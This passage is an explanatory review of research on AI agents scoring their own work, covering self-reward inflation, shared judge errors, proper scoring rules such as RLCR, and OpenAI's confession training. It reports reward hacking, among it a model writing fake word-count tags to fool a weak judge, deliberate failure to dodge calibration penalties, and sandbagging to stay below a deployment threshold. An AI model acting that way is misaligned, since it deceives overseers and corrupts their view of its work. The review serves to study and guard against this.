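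Accuracy in the first two rows is artificially low because Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and told it to return only a final answer and a short trace, to leave room for a large gap. A developer who let the model reason about school maths would get results closer to the third row, so the headline result is a poor guide to how much inflation to expect on easy tasks.

Harder tasks produce low accuracy without any such restriction. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30 per cent of recent programming problems with reasoning on. Zhou had the model write 16 programs for each problem and judge them itself. With a single program per problem, the gap between the model's scores and the actual pass rate was 0.20. When the model chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 0.59, although the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. The software agents that Kaddour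 and colleagues studied succeeded on 22 to 35 per cent of their tasks, so their gap could be as large as 0.65 to 0.78.

### Errors that other judges share

To test whether a judge from another model family would catch these errors, Zhou had several other models judge the 4B model's answers from before and after training. The figures come from one of the three repeats.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
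|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Youden's J for the model's own judge fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the judge could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Llama's J fell from 0.27 to 0.08, even though Llama was not used in the training.

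Zhou's explanation is that all these judges saw the same answer and working but had no correct answer to compare them with, so they judged how plausible both looked. An invented example shows why adding judges then helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. Suppose half of the wrong answers look sound, and each of three judges accepts 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. Each judge accepts 60 per cent of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept 0.6³, or 22 per cent. Because they tend to accept the same sound-looking answers, all three accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³, or 38 per cent. If training makes every wrong answer look sound, that rises to 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

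In Zhou's test, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers. Given how many wrong answers each judge accepted individually, about 497 would have passed all three if their errors had been unrelated. Shared errors therefore added about 17 per cent to that number, and most of the unanimous mistakes came from each judge being too lenient.

Using all three judges as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41 to 73 per cent, without changing accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in this training, accepted 56 per cent of the wrong answers before it and 85 per cent afterwards.

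### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the agent's answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the agent's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge then accepted only 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, even though it could see the agent's answer all along.

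Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing an answer first makes the judge more likely to agree with it. A judge that commits to its own answer first accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of these problems alone, so if its answers didn't depend on the agent's, it could make the same mistake at most 7 per cent of the time. The 71.9 per cent is about ten times that limit, so the judge told to recompute can't have been working independently.

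The 1.2 per cent comes from a sample with only about 90 wrong answers, so it represents roughly one mistake. A related test on the full test set gives firmer support. When the judge solved the problems without seeing the agent's answers, it accepted 1.0 to 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers.

Anchoring may not explain the whole improvement, because extra room to reason might account for some of it. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems alone in the Gemma experiments could write 2,048 and had its reasoning switched on. It also helps that the judge could solve most of the problems, whereas the agent, with its reasoning suppressed, could solve only about a fifth.

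Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't do the task. On the programming problems, requiring the judge to answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

Zhou also used the judge that worked alone as the training reward. In three repeats, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so inflation never began. The agent's accuracy didn't improve either. Even training on correct answers had raised accuracy by only 0.03, so this agent had little chance to earn more reward through better work.

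The method needs a final answer that a program can match, and most agent runs don't have one. For a code fix, a judge could perhaps write its own tests before reading the patch, but Zhou leaves that kind of commitment to future work.

### Self-scores in games

Agents take many steps and can misjudge any of them. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) tested this with seven models and seven text-based games. At every step, the agent chose a move and predicted its immediate reward. The game calculated the real reward but didn't show it to the agent. The agent could use its record of moves and self-scores, or a summary of it, in later games.

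The table shows how often the self-score and the real reward agreed on whether a move had earned anything, over 116,117 moves.

| Game | Agreed | Agent expected a reward but got none | Agent expected none but got a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50% | 37% | 14% |
| Trust Evolution | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Minesweeper | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| Nullify | 83% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Tetris | 85% | 15% | 0.2% |
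| Snake | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Plants vs Zombies | 88% | 3% | 9% |

In five of the games, the agents were more likely to overrate a move than to underrate it. They rated moves poorly in the chess task, where an answer with several pieces to place could look complete even if some were in the wrong place, and in Trust Evolution, where the reward depends on an opponent's hidden strategy. Their ratings agreed better with the actual rewards in other games, partly because many moves earn nothing and are easy to predict. In Plants vs Zombies, the agents usually predicted correctly whether a move would earn something but were badly wrong about how much.

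More accurate self-scores didn't predict improvement. Shi and colleagues compared the accuracy of the self-scores in each block of practice games with the change in the agent's performance at the next test. The correlation was −0.01 for agreement and −0.02 for accuracy about the size of the reward. One possible reason is that an agent can identify a failed move without being able to identify a better one. However, each test consisted of only three games, so noise could hide a modest relationship.

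The agents in this test gained nothing by inflating their scores. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on moves it had scored highly, leaving out or correcting the rest. Its score in the game Trust Evolution rose from 0 to as much as 30, and it beat its starting score at 18 of 19 later checkpoints. In Plants vs Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there. Its gains in Chess and Snake were small or temporary, and its scores in the other three games stayed at zero.

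Shi and colleagues list unreliable self-scores as one possible cause of the drop, along with overfitting and the stricter rules used in the tests. Telling these explanations apart would require a matching run trained on the real rewards.

### When self-scoring has helped

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) also trained a model on GSM8K with its own verdicts. After Qwen3-4B-Base solved a problem, a separate call put the question "Is the answer correct?" to the same model. The reward was the log probability the model gave to "Yes". At first, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent, almost as quickly as with a reward based on the correct answers.

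The problem set was the same as Zhou's, and the model was closely related. The most obvious difference is that this model could write out a full solution, so it could earn more reward by solving more problems. Zhou's model had little room to improve that way. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that this was the cause.

A frozen copy of the judge gave about the same results as the changing one. Training here rewarded only the solutions, not the judge's verdicts, unlike in the naive version of Dash and colleagues' method. This may be why the changing judge did not make the results worse.

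When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model began to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent the collapse.

Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the correct answers to 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw them for 1 per cent. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

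Using the logarithm of the judge's probability as the reward may also help. On an unlabelled problem, persuading the judge to raise its probability of a yes from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the model's reward by only about 0.1. On a labelled problem, the judge can identify a wrong answer. If it gives that answer a 0.001 probability of a yes, the reward is about 6.9 lower than for a right answer. One labelled problem could therefore outweigh about 70 unlabelled ones. A score between 0 and 1 wouldn't have this effect, so a developer who uses one may need to label more than 1 per cent of the problems.

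Self-scoring has also worked on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *Self Rewarding Self Improvement* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, also known as RLSR, and tests it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 7 × 3 − 2 = 19. The player has to search for the right combination but can check it with a little arithmetic.

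Simonds and colleagues trained a model with a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judging its answers. With the best of four sets of judging instructions, the model improved by about 20 per cent over its starting point, as much as when a program checked the answers. With the other three, it eventually began giving wrong answers that the judge accepted. The training reward needed no reference answers, but the researchers used a program to check the answers and find out which instructions worked.

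They then had the model write its own calculus problems, solve them and judge the solutions. The model scored 43 per cent on an integration exam, which they describe as an 8 per cent improvement, while GPT-4o scored 42 per cent. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is one or two problems at most. In an earlier test on simpler integrals, the judge accepted about 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejected about 10 per cent of right ones, but the model still improved.

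The result also depends on which answers the model tends to give before training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards based on a model's confidence, or on a majority vote among its answers, make the model more certain of the answers it already tends to give. If it gives the same answer to a problem on 60 per cent of attempts, a majority-vote reward pushes that share towards 100 per cent, whether the answer is right or wrong. Training therefore helps at first if the model's most common answers are mostly right.

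He et al. found that performance eventually fell with every such reward they tried, although training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a network learns to give the same answer to every problem. The majority vote is then unanimous, so the reward is at its maximum, but accuracy is no better than chance. Not every run ended this way. He et al. also report preliminary evidence that training a model on checks of its own answers can avoid the collapse when checking is easier than answering.

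Self-scoring has helped when the model could still improve without gaming the scores, could check an answer more easily than find one, and started with mostly correct judgements. The gains have lasted longest when the developer also stopped training in time or supplied some correct answers. Long agent runs often don't meet these conditions. The agents that rated software patches could barely rank working patches above broken ones, and checking a patch without running it may be almost as hard as writing it. A developer who trains on self-scores should at least keep a set of tasks with hidden outcome checks, as Zhou did, and stop training if the scores rise while the success rate on those tasks does not.

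## Training agents to report accurate scores

If an agent's reward is the score it gives itself, it can increase its reward by writing a higher number. The developer can remove this incentive by establishing the outcome separately and rewarding the agent for the accuracy of its score. The agent states the probability that its run succeeded, a test or reference answer shows whether it did, and the agent loses more reward the further its stated probability was from the outcome. An agent that writes 1 after every run therefore receives the full penalty for each failure.

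The penalty needs some care, though. Some reasonable-looking penalties teach an agent to exaggerate, and others teach it to fail on purpose.

### Which penalty makes honesty pay

Suppose a run has a probability p of success, given everything the agent has seen, and the agent reports q. With squared error, the penalty is (1 − q)² after a success and q² after a failure. On average that comes to:

expected penalty = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

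Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q², which equals:

(q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The squared-error penalty is the Brier score from earlier, applied to each run separately.

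Absolute error looks like a milder version of the same thing, but it isn't proper:

expected penalty = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q = p + q × (1 − 2p)

The expected absolute error is linear in the reported score, q. If the chance of success, p, is above 0.5, the error falls as q rises, so the best report is 1. If p is below 0.5, the best report is 0. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of success has an expected error of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1. Training on absolute error therefore rewards an agent for giving the same score to a run that will probably succeed and a run that almost certainly will.

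### Why the outcome has to stay in the reward

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent minimises its expected penalty on a given run by honestly reporting its chance of success, p. But training also changes what the agent does in its runs. An agent that reports honestly expects a penalty of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. With a 30 per cent chance of success, it expects a penalty of 0.21. It can avoid this penalty by giving a worthless answer and reporting 0, which is much easier than becoming sure of success.

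In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer questions and continued the training with squared error as the only reward. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of zero.

Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), puts the outcome back:

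reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

If an agent honestly reports its chance of success, p, its expected reward is p − p × (1 − p), which is p², so a higher chance of success always increases the expected reward. The expected reward is 0.09 at a 30 per cent chance of success, 0.36 at 60 per cent, and 0 if the agent fails on purpose.

Four runs from the ten-run table show how the reward changes:

| Run | Outcome | Self-score | Reward if the score is the reward | Reward under RLCR |
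|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | success | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 4 | failure | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.90 |
| 10 | failure | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.49 |

If the agent had given run 10 a score of 0.2, it would have lost only 0.04.

The reward for success also has to be large enough. If a success earned only 0.5 instead of 1, the expected reward would be p² − 0.5p, which is negative when the chance of success p is between 0 and 50 per cent. An agent in that range would again do better to fail on purpose.

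Damani and colleagues prove that raising the chance of success always increases an agent's expected reward if the penalty on its reported score after a success never exceeds the penalty after a failure by more than the reward for success. A slightly higher chance of success turns a few failures into successes. Each of these adds the reward for success but replaces the failure penalty with the success penalty. For squared error, for example, the difference between the two penalties at an honest report p is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1.

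The logarithmic rule fails this test, although it is proper. Its penalty is −log q after a success and −log(1 − q) after a failure, and the gap between the two penalties grows without limit as q approaches zero. If success brings a reward of 1, an honest agent whose chance of success is below about 65 per cent would get a higher expected reward by making sure it fails.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. After training with the logarithmic rule, it gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. After training with squared error, it guessed correctly 34.4 per cent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. This collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, where the model answered 59.5 per cent of questions correctly with the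 logarithmic rule and 62.1 per cent with squared error.

Rewarding accurate scores may still leave an agent slow to learn hard tasks. Under RLCR, a run with a reported score of q earns 2q − q² if it succeeds and −q² if it fails, so success adds 2q to the reward. That is 1.8 at a score of 0.9 but only 0.1 at 0.05, whereas success always adds 1 under an ordinary outcome reward. An agent that honestly reports a low score therefore gains little from a rare success. This might help to explain why a Brier-based reward roughly halved accuracy in one of Xuan and colleagues' experiments with tools.

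### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, two of which contained the answer. The researchers removed none, one or both of those two, so the model could often only guess. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence.

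Ordinary training on correct answers gave 63.0 per cent accuracy, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. RLCR gave 62.1 per cent accuracy, a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On mathematics, the two methods were again almost equal in accuracy, but with RLCR the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26 and the AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.47.

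Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when they prompted it to skip the analysis.

A second model can also predict whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier to do this for the ordinary model's answers. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and ranked the mathematics answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78. But with this method, a developer has to train and run two large models.

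### Forecasts by agents

An agent has more evidence for judging its own work than a model that only answers a question, because it sees the results of its actions. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether agents use this evidence. The agents wrote database queries, saw the results or error messages, and then stated whether they had answered the user's question correctly. This yes-or-no score can't distinguish a probable success from a near-certain one.

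Ordinary GRPO can make an agent's closing statement about whether it succeeded less accurate, because it rewards or penalizes everything in a run together. If an agent fails and truthfully admits it, the penalty makes the admission less likely too. Zhu adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the statement matches the outcome, then removes it after two-thirds of training so that the agent can focus on the task. The bonus is so small compared with the reward of 1 for success that the agent never gains by failing on purpose.

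A 7-billion-parameter multi-turn agent reached 75.1 per cent accuracy after ordinary training and 76.5 per cent with the bonus. Of the answers it flagged as wrong, 44.4 per cent were actually right after ordinary training, compared with 7.7 per cent with the bonus. The error rate among answers it called correct hardly changed, going from 22.8 to 22.4 per cent.

Those averages imply that the agent trained with the bonus flagged fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, although 23.5 per cent were wrong. It caught only about one error in sixteen, compared with about one in seven after ordinary training. Its flags became trustworthy mainly because it raised so few. Results were better for a 3-billion-parameter agent that wrote a single query. Almost all of its flags were right, and it caught just under 30 per cent of its errors. Zhu tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

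In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), an agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld stated at every step the probability that the run would succeed. As in RLCR, the reward combined the final outcome with the squared error of that step's forecast. It also included small terms for correct formatting and for keeping the scores spread out. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B once with each of four versions of this reward, using six attempts at every task.

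Training reduced calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning how rare success was. Only 5.7 per cent of the steps belonged to successful runs, yet the untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475. An agent that gave 0.057 for every step would have had a calibration error near zero.

The rankings improved less. Over the first three steps of each run, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded for success and correct formatting, but not for accurate forecasts, reached 0.71. The agents solved about as many tasks as before, roughly one in five.

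When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the improvement disappeared. The agents had learned to predict which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. On the 7 to 13 tasks that could be compared directly before and after training, all four trained agents did slightly worse than the untrained one, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

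The training method probably encouraged this. When all six attempts at a task failed, the reward pushed down the agent's confidence for that task at every step, including the first. Before training, the agent's most likely first-step score was exactly 0.50 on each of 64 tasks. After training, the first-step score carried some information.

A developer can use such a forecast to hand difficult tasks to a person early. After training, 56 to 66 per cent of the early steps in the top 10 per cent by confidence belonged to successful runs, compared with 49 per cent before training. The forecast would be nearly useless as a GRPO reward, because GRPO compares only attempts at the same task.

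On TextWorld, another set of text games, a newly trained agent did get better at telling successful attempts at a task from failed ones early in the run. AUROC within a task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the full run. Every attempt at a task begins with the same observation, so the first-step gain must come from the agent's first action. This result comes from one version of the reward, and a similar experiment with a simulated online shop was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

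Hathidara also compared penalties using recorded shopping runs. Absolute error produced an AUROC of 0.84 and squared error 0.86, with overlapping margins of error. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so this result doesn't show that absolute error produces honest probabilities.

### Self-scores that guide the update

Other methods use the self-score to decide how strongly the agent learns from a run or step, and not all of them reward accurate scores.

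In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model predict whether its answer would succeed or fail, or report that it was unsure, before a verifier scored the answer. When the prediction was wrong, they gave the answer extra weight in the training update, normally double. Doubling the weight pushes the model twice as strongly away from a failed answer that it predicted would succeed, and twice as strongly toward a successful answer that it predicted would fail.

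This method does not reward correct predictions. Zhang and colleagues expect predictions to improve because the same parameters produce both the answers and the predictions, but they call this a motivation, not a guarantee. Wrong predictions can also become rarer without any improvement in forecasting. For example, a model that always predicts success will be wrong less often as it gets better at the task.

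They therefore included a control that gave extra weight to random answers. On science questions, 34.2 per cent of predicted successes were failures after ordinary training, compared with 33.3 per cent with random weights and 20.9 to 24.9 per cent with the new method, depending on the size of the extra weight. This suggests that choosing the mismatches helps reduce overconfidence. Average accuracy, however, was similar, at 65.4 per cent with random weights and 64.0 to 65.8 per cent with the method. On tool-use tasks, only one of the three weight settings had a clearly lower rate of overconfident failures than the random control.

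In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept self-approval as part of the reward but tied it to real progress. After each run, the agent marked every action as useful or not, and the marks became rewards for those actions. This gives the agent frequent feedback in games that rarely award points. Without a correction, it also reinforces the agent's bad judgement. One model approved 81 per cent of its "inventory" actions, which only list what the player is carrying. After training on these marks, "inventory" made up 24 per cent of its actions.

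The correction compares the share of actions the agent approved with the share of available points it earned. The bonus is +1 for a gap of up to 0.1 and falls steadily to −1 at a gap of 0.6. For example, an agent that earns 40 per cent of the points would get +1 for approving half of its actions and −0.6 for approving 90 per cent.

Across three text environments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 28.2 per cent on validation tasks after training on the environment's points alone. Adding uncorrected self-approval raised the average to 32.8 per cent, and correcting the self-approval raised it to 36.5 per cent. However, the correction checks only the average for a run, so an agent that approved the wrong half of its actions could still collect the full bonus.

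*Evaluate-as-Action* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied self-scores to web-style research, in which an agent searches an encyclopedia several times before it answers. After each search, the agent scored the results from 0 to 10. Training then weighted each part of the run by how its score compared with the others. If two searches score 9 and 3, the part around the first gets about 1.5 times the usual weight and the part around the second about 0.8 times.

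The 7-billion-parameter agent answered an average of 47.1 per cent of questions correctly over seven data sets, compared with 45.5 per cent for the best competing method. It did better on all four sets of questions that needed several facts and worse on all three sets of simpler ones, though on one of those the gap was only 0.3 points. These results show that the scores were useful but not that they were accurate, because the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. The rule also discourages the agent's highest-rated search most strongly when a run fails, even if that search returned good results and the mistake came later.

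### Learning to predict a judge's scores

Many tasks have no outcome to compare a score with. For such tasks, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) used another model's scores as the target in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*. Their model answered open-ended requests, then predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

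Even before training, Qwen3-4B predicted these scores well above chance when given a few examples. The training alternated between two phases. In the first, the model earned reward for answers that GPT-5.4 rated highly and for predictions close to those ratings. In the second, it learned to reproduce the ratings of its own answers. The updates in this phase targeted only the score tokens so that the answers would stay the same. The training used only 160 different examples in total.

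Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a judge on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.75 on one benchmark and from about 0.51 to 0.61 on two others, and GPT-5.4 rated the answers slightly higher. They call this agreement calibration, but it doesn't measure how often the answers were right.

An agent trained to predict the judge's score can be rewarded for reporting a wrong one. Suppose the agent's patch leaves a crash in place, but the judge gives it 8 because the explanation is convincing. The agent earns the full reward for accuracy if it predicts 8, and less if it predicts 2 because it has noticed the crash. Its predictions therefore come to reflect the judge's leniency, style preferences and failure to notice some flaws. Because the agent is also rewarded when its answers get high ratings, it may learn to exploit these weaknesses.

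Zhang and colleagues report that the gains persisted when judges not used in training rated the answers, so the model hadn't learned only GPT-5.4's peculiarities. But judges can share mistakes, and Zhou found that several model families accepted the same wrong answers. A developer who would have trusted the judge can still use this kind of self-score as a cheaper substitute, for example to choose the best of several drafts.

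### Confessions

A forecast gives the probability that a run failed, but not what went wrong. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the developer asks the model to report this in a written confession after it has answered. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or difficult decisions.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that reward applies only to the confession. If the model cheated on the task and fooled the task judge, it keeps the task reward and earns more for admitting what it did. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where callers can turn themselves in and collect the reward.

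Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation for numerical scores. They applied the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not to the answer. This avoided the collapse into empty answers and kept accuracy at 62.0 per cent, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI counts this as a share of all cases, including those without a violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

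In one test, the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge got worse at spotting violations as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the violations.

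Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing odds. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But an honest admission can point to the exact sentence with the wrong length, which even a weak judge can check. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward in the confession.

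However, a judge still has to grade the confession. OpenAI trains without labels that establish whether the model complied, so a report earns the reward if the judge finds it honest. The argument therefore depends on the truth being easier to support than a lie. That seems likely for a false word count or a rigged test. It is less clear for a long run with hundreds of actions, where a plausible denial may be easier to write than an accurate account, and the judge may be unable to check either.

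Confessions also help least when the model hasn't noticed its failure. OpenAI found that most violations that confessions missed came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had overlooked, not from attempts to mislead. The software agents that overrated their broken patches may have had this problem, and an incentive to confess can't reveal a bug that the agent has missed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the instructions in its report but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

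In a follow-up with an improved version of the training, admissions became more common on most tests but apparently less common on one. In that test, the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it gave them to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which developed the method and describes it as a proof of concept that it hasn't yet trained at large scale.

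### Why ask for a score when the outcome is known

Except for confessions and the scores that predict a judge's rating, these methods need training runs with known outcomes. Developers don't need the agent's scores for those runs, but training on them is meant to make the scores useful on later runs whose outcomes are unknown. This works only if the accuracy carries over. For example, a user's request to reorganise a folder has no hidden tests, but if the agent reported a reliable score of 0.3, the user would know to check the result.

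Damani and colleagues provide the best evidence that some of the improvement carries over to other kinds of questions. They tested the model trained on HotpotQA on six other sets of questions, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science. Its average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. Its AUROC was 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA. The separate classifier's AUROC was only 0.58, so learning to answer and to forecast together may have helped.

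The model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 on that task but 0.21 on others, which is seven times as high. A developer who expected the lower error to hold elsewhere would be badly misled. The model trained on mathematics transferred less well, with a calibration error of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects.

Good calibration in a new area can also be a coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the ordinary model looked well calibrated because it gave nearly every answer a confidence of 85 to 100 per cent and happened to be right about 90 per cent of the time. It was just as confident on the subjects where it did badly.

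The evidence for agents is much narrower. Hathidara tested forecasts on new tasks, but in the same kind of environment used for training. The TextWorld agent learned from TextWorld outcomes, so its results don't show that forecasting skill transfers to other environments.

Zhu also used trained self-assessments as a reward, without outcomes. He took two partly trained 3-billion-parameter database agents, one trained with the calibration bonus and one without, and continued to train each on its own yes-or-no verdicts. He blocked updates to the verdicts themselves, so the agents couldn't directly learn to say yes more often. Accuracy rose from 67.1 to 69.9 per cent for the agent trained with the bonus, and from 68.3 to 68.8 per cent for the other.

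The second agent soon approved nearly all of its work, which left almost no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. The first approved about 83 per cent, well above its accuracy, but it disapproved of enough for GRPO to keep learning. This is encouraging evidence that accurate self-scores can postpone the collapse seen in agents that reward themselves. However, the extra training was short, and the tasks were database queries like those the agents had learned to judge themselves on.

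None of these studies trained an agent on work that a program can check and then measured its self-scores on work that only people can check. An agent trained with software tests learns to predict whether its work will pass them, but the success of a report or a travel plan may depend on things that no test covers.

A developer can measure the average gap between score and success rate on runs that have no automatic test by having people check a random sample of them. Checking 200 runs gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the large overconfidence of untrained agents. If the scores later become a reward on those runs, the agent can again gain by raising them, so the checks have to continue as long as the training does.
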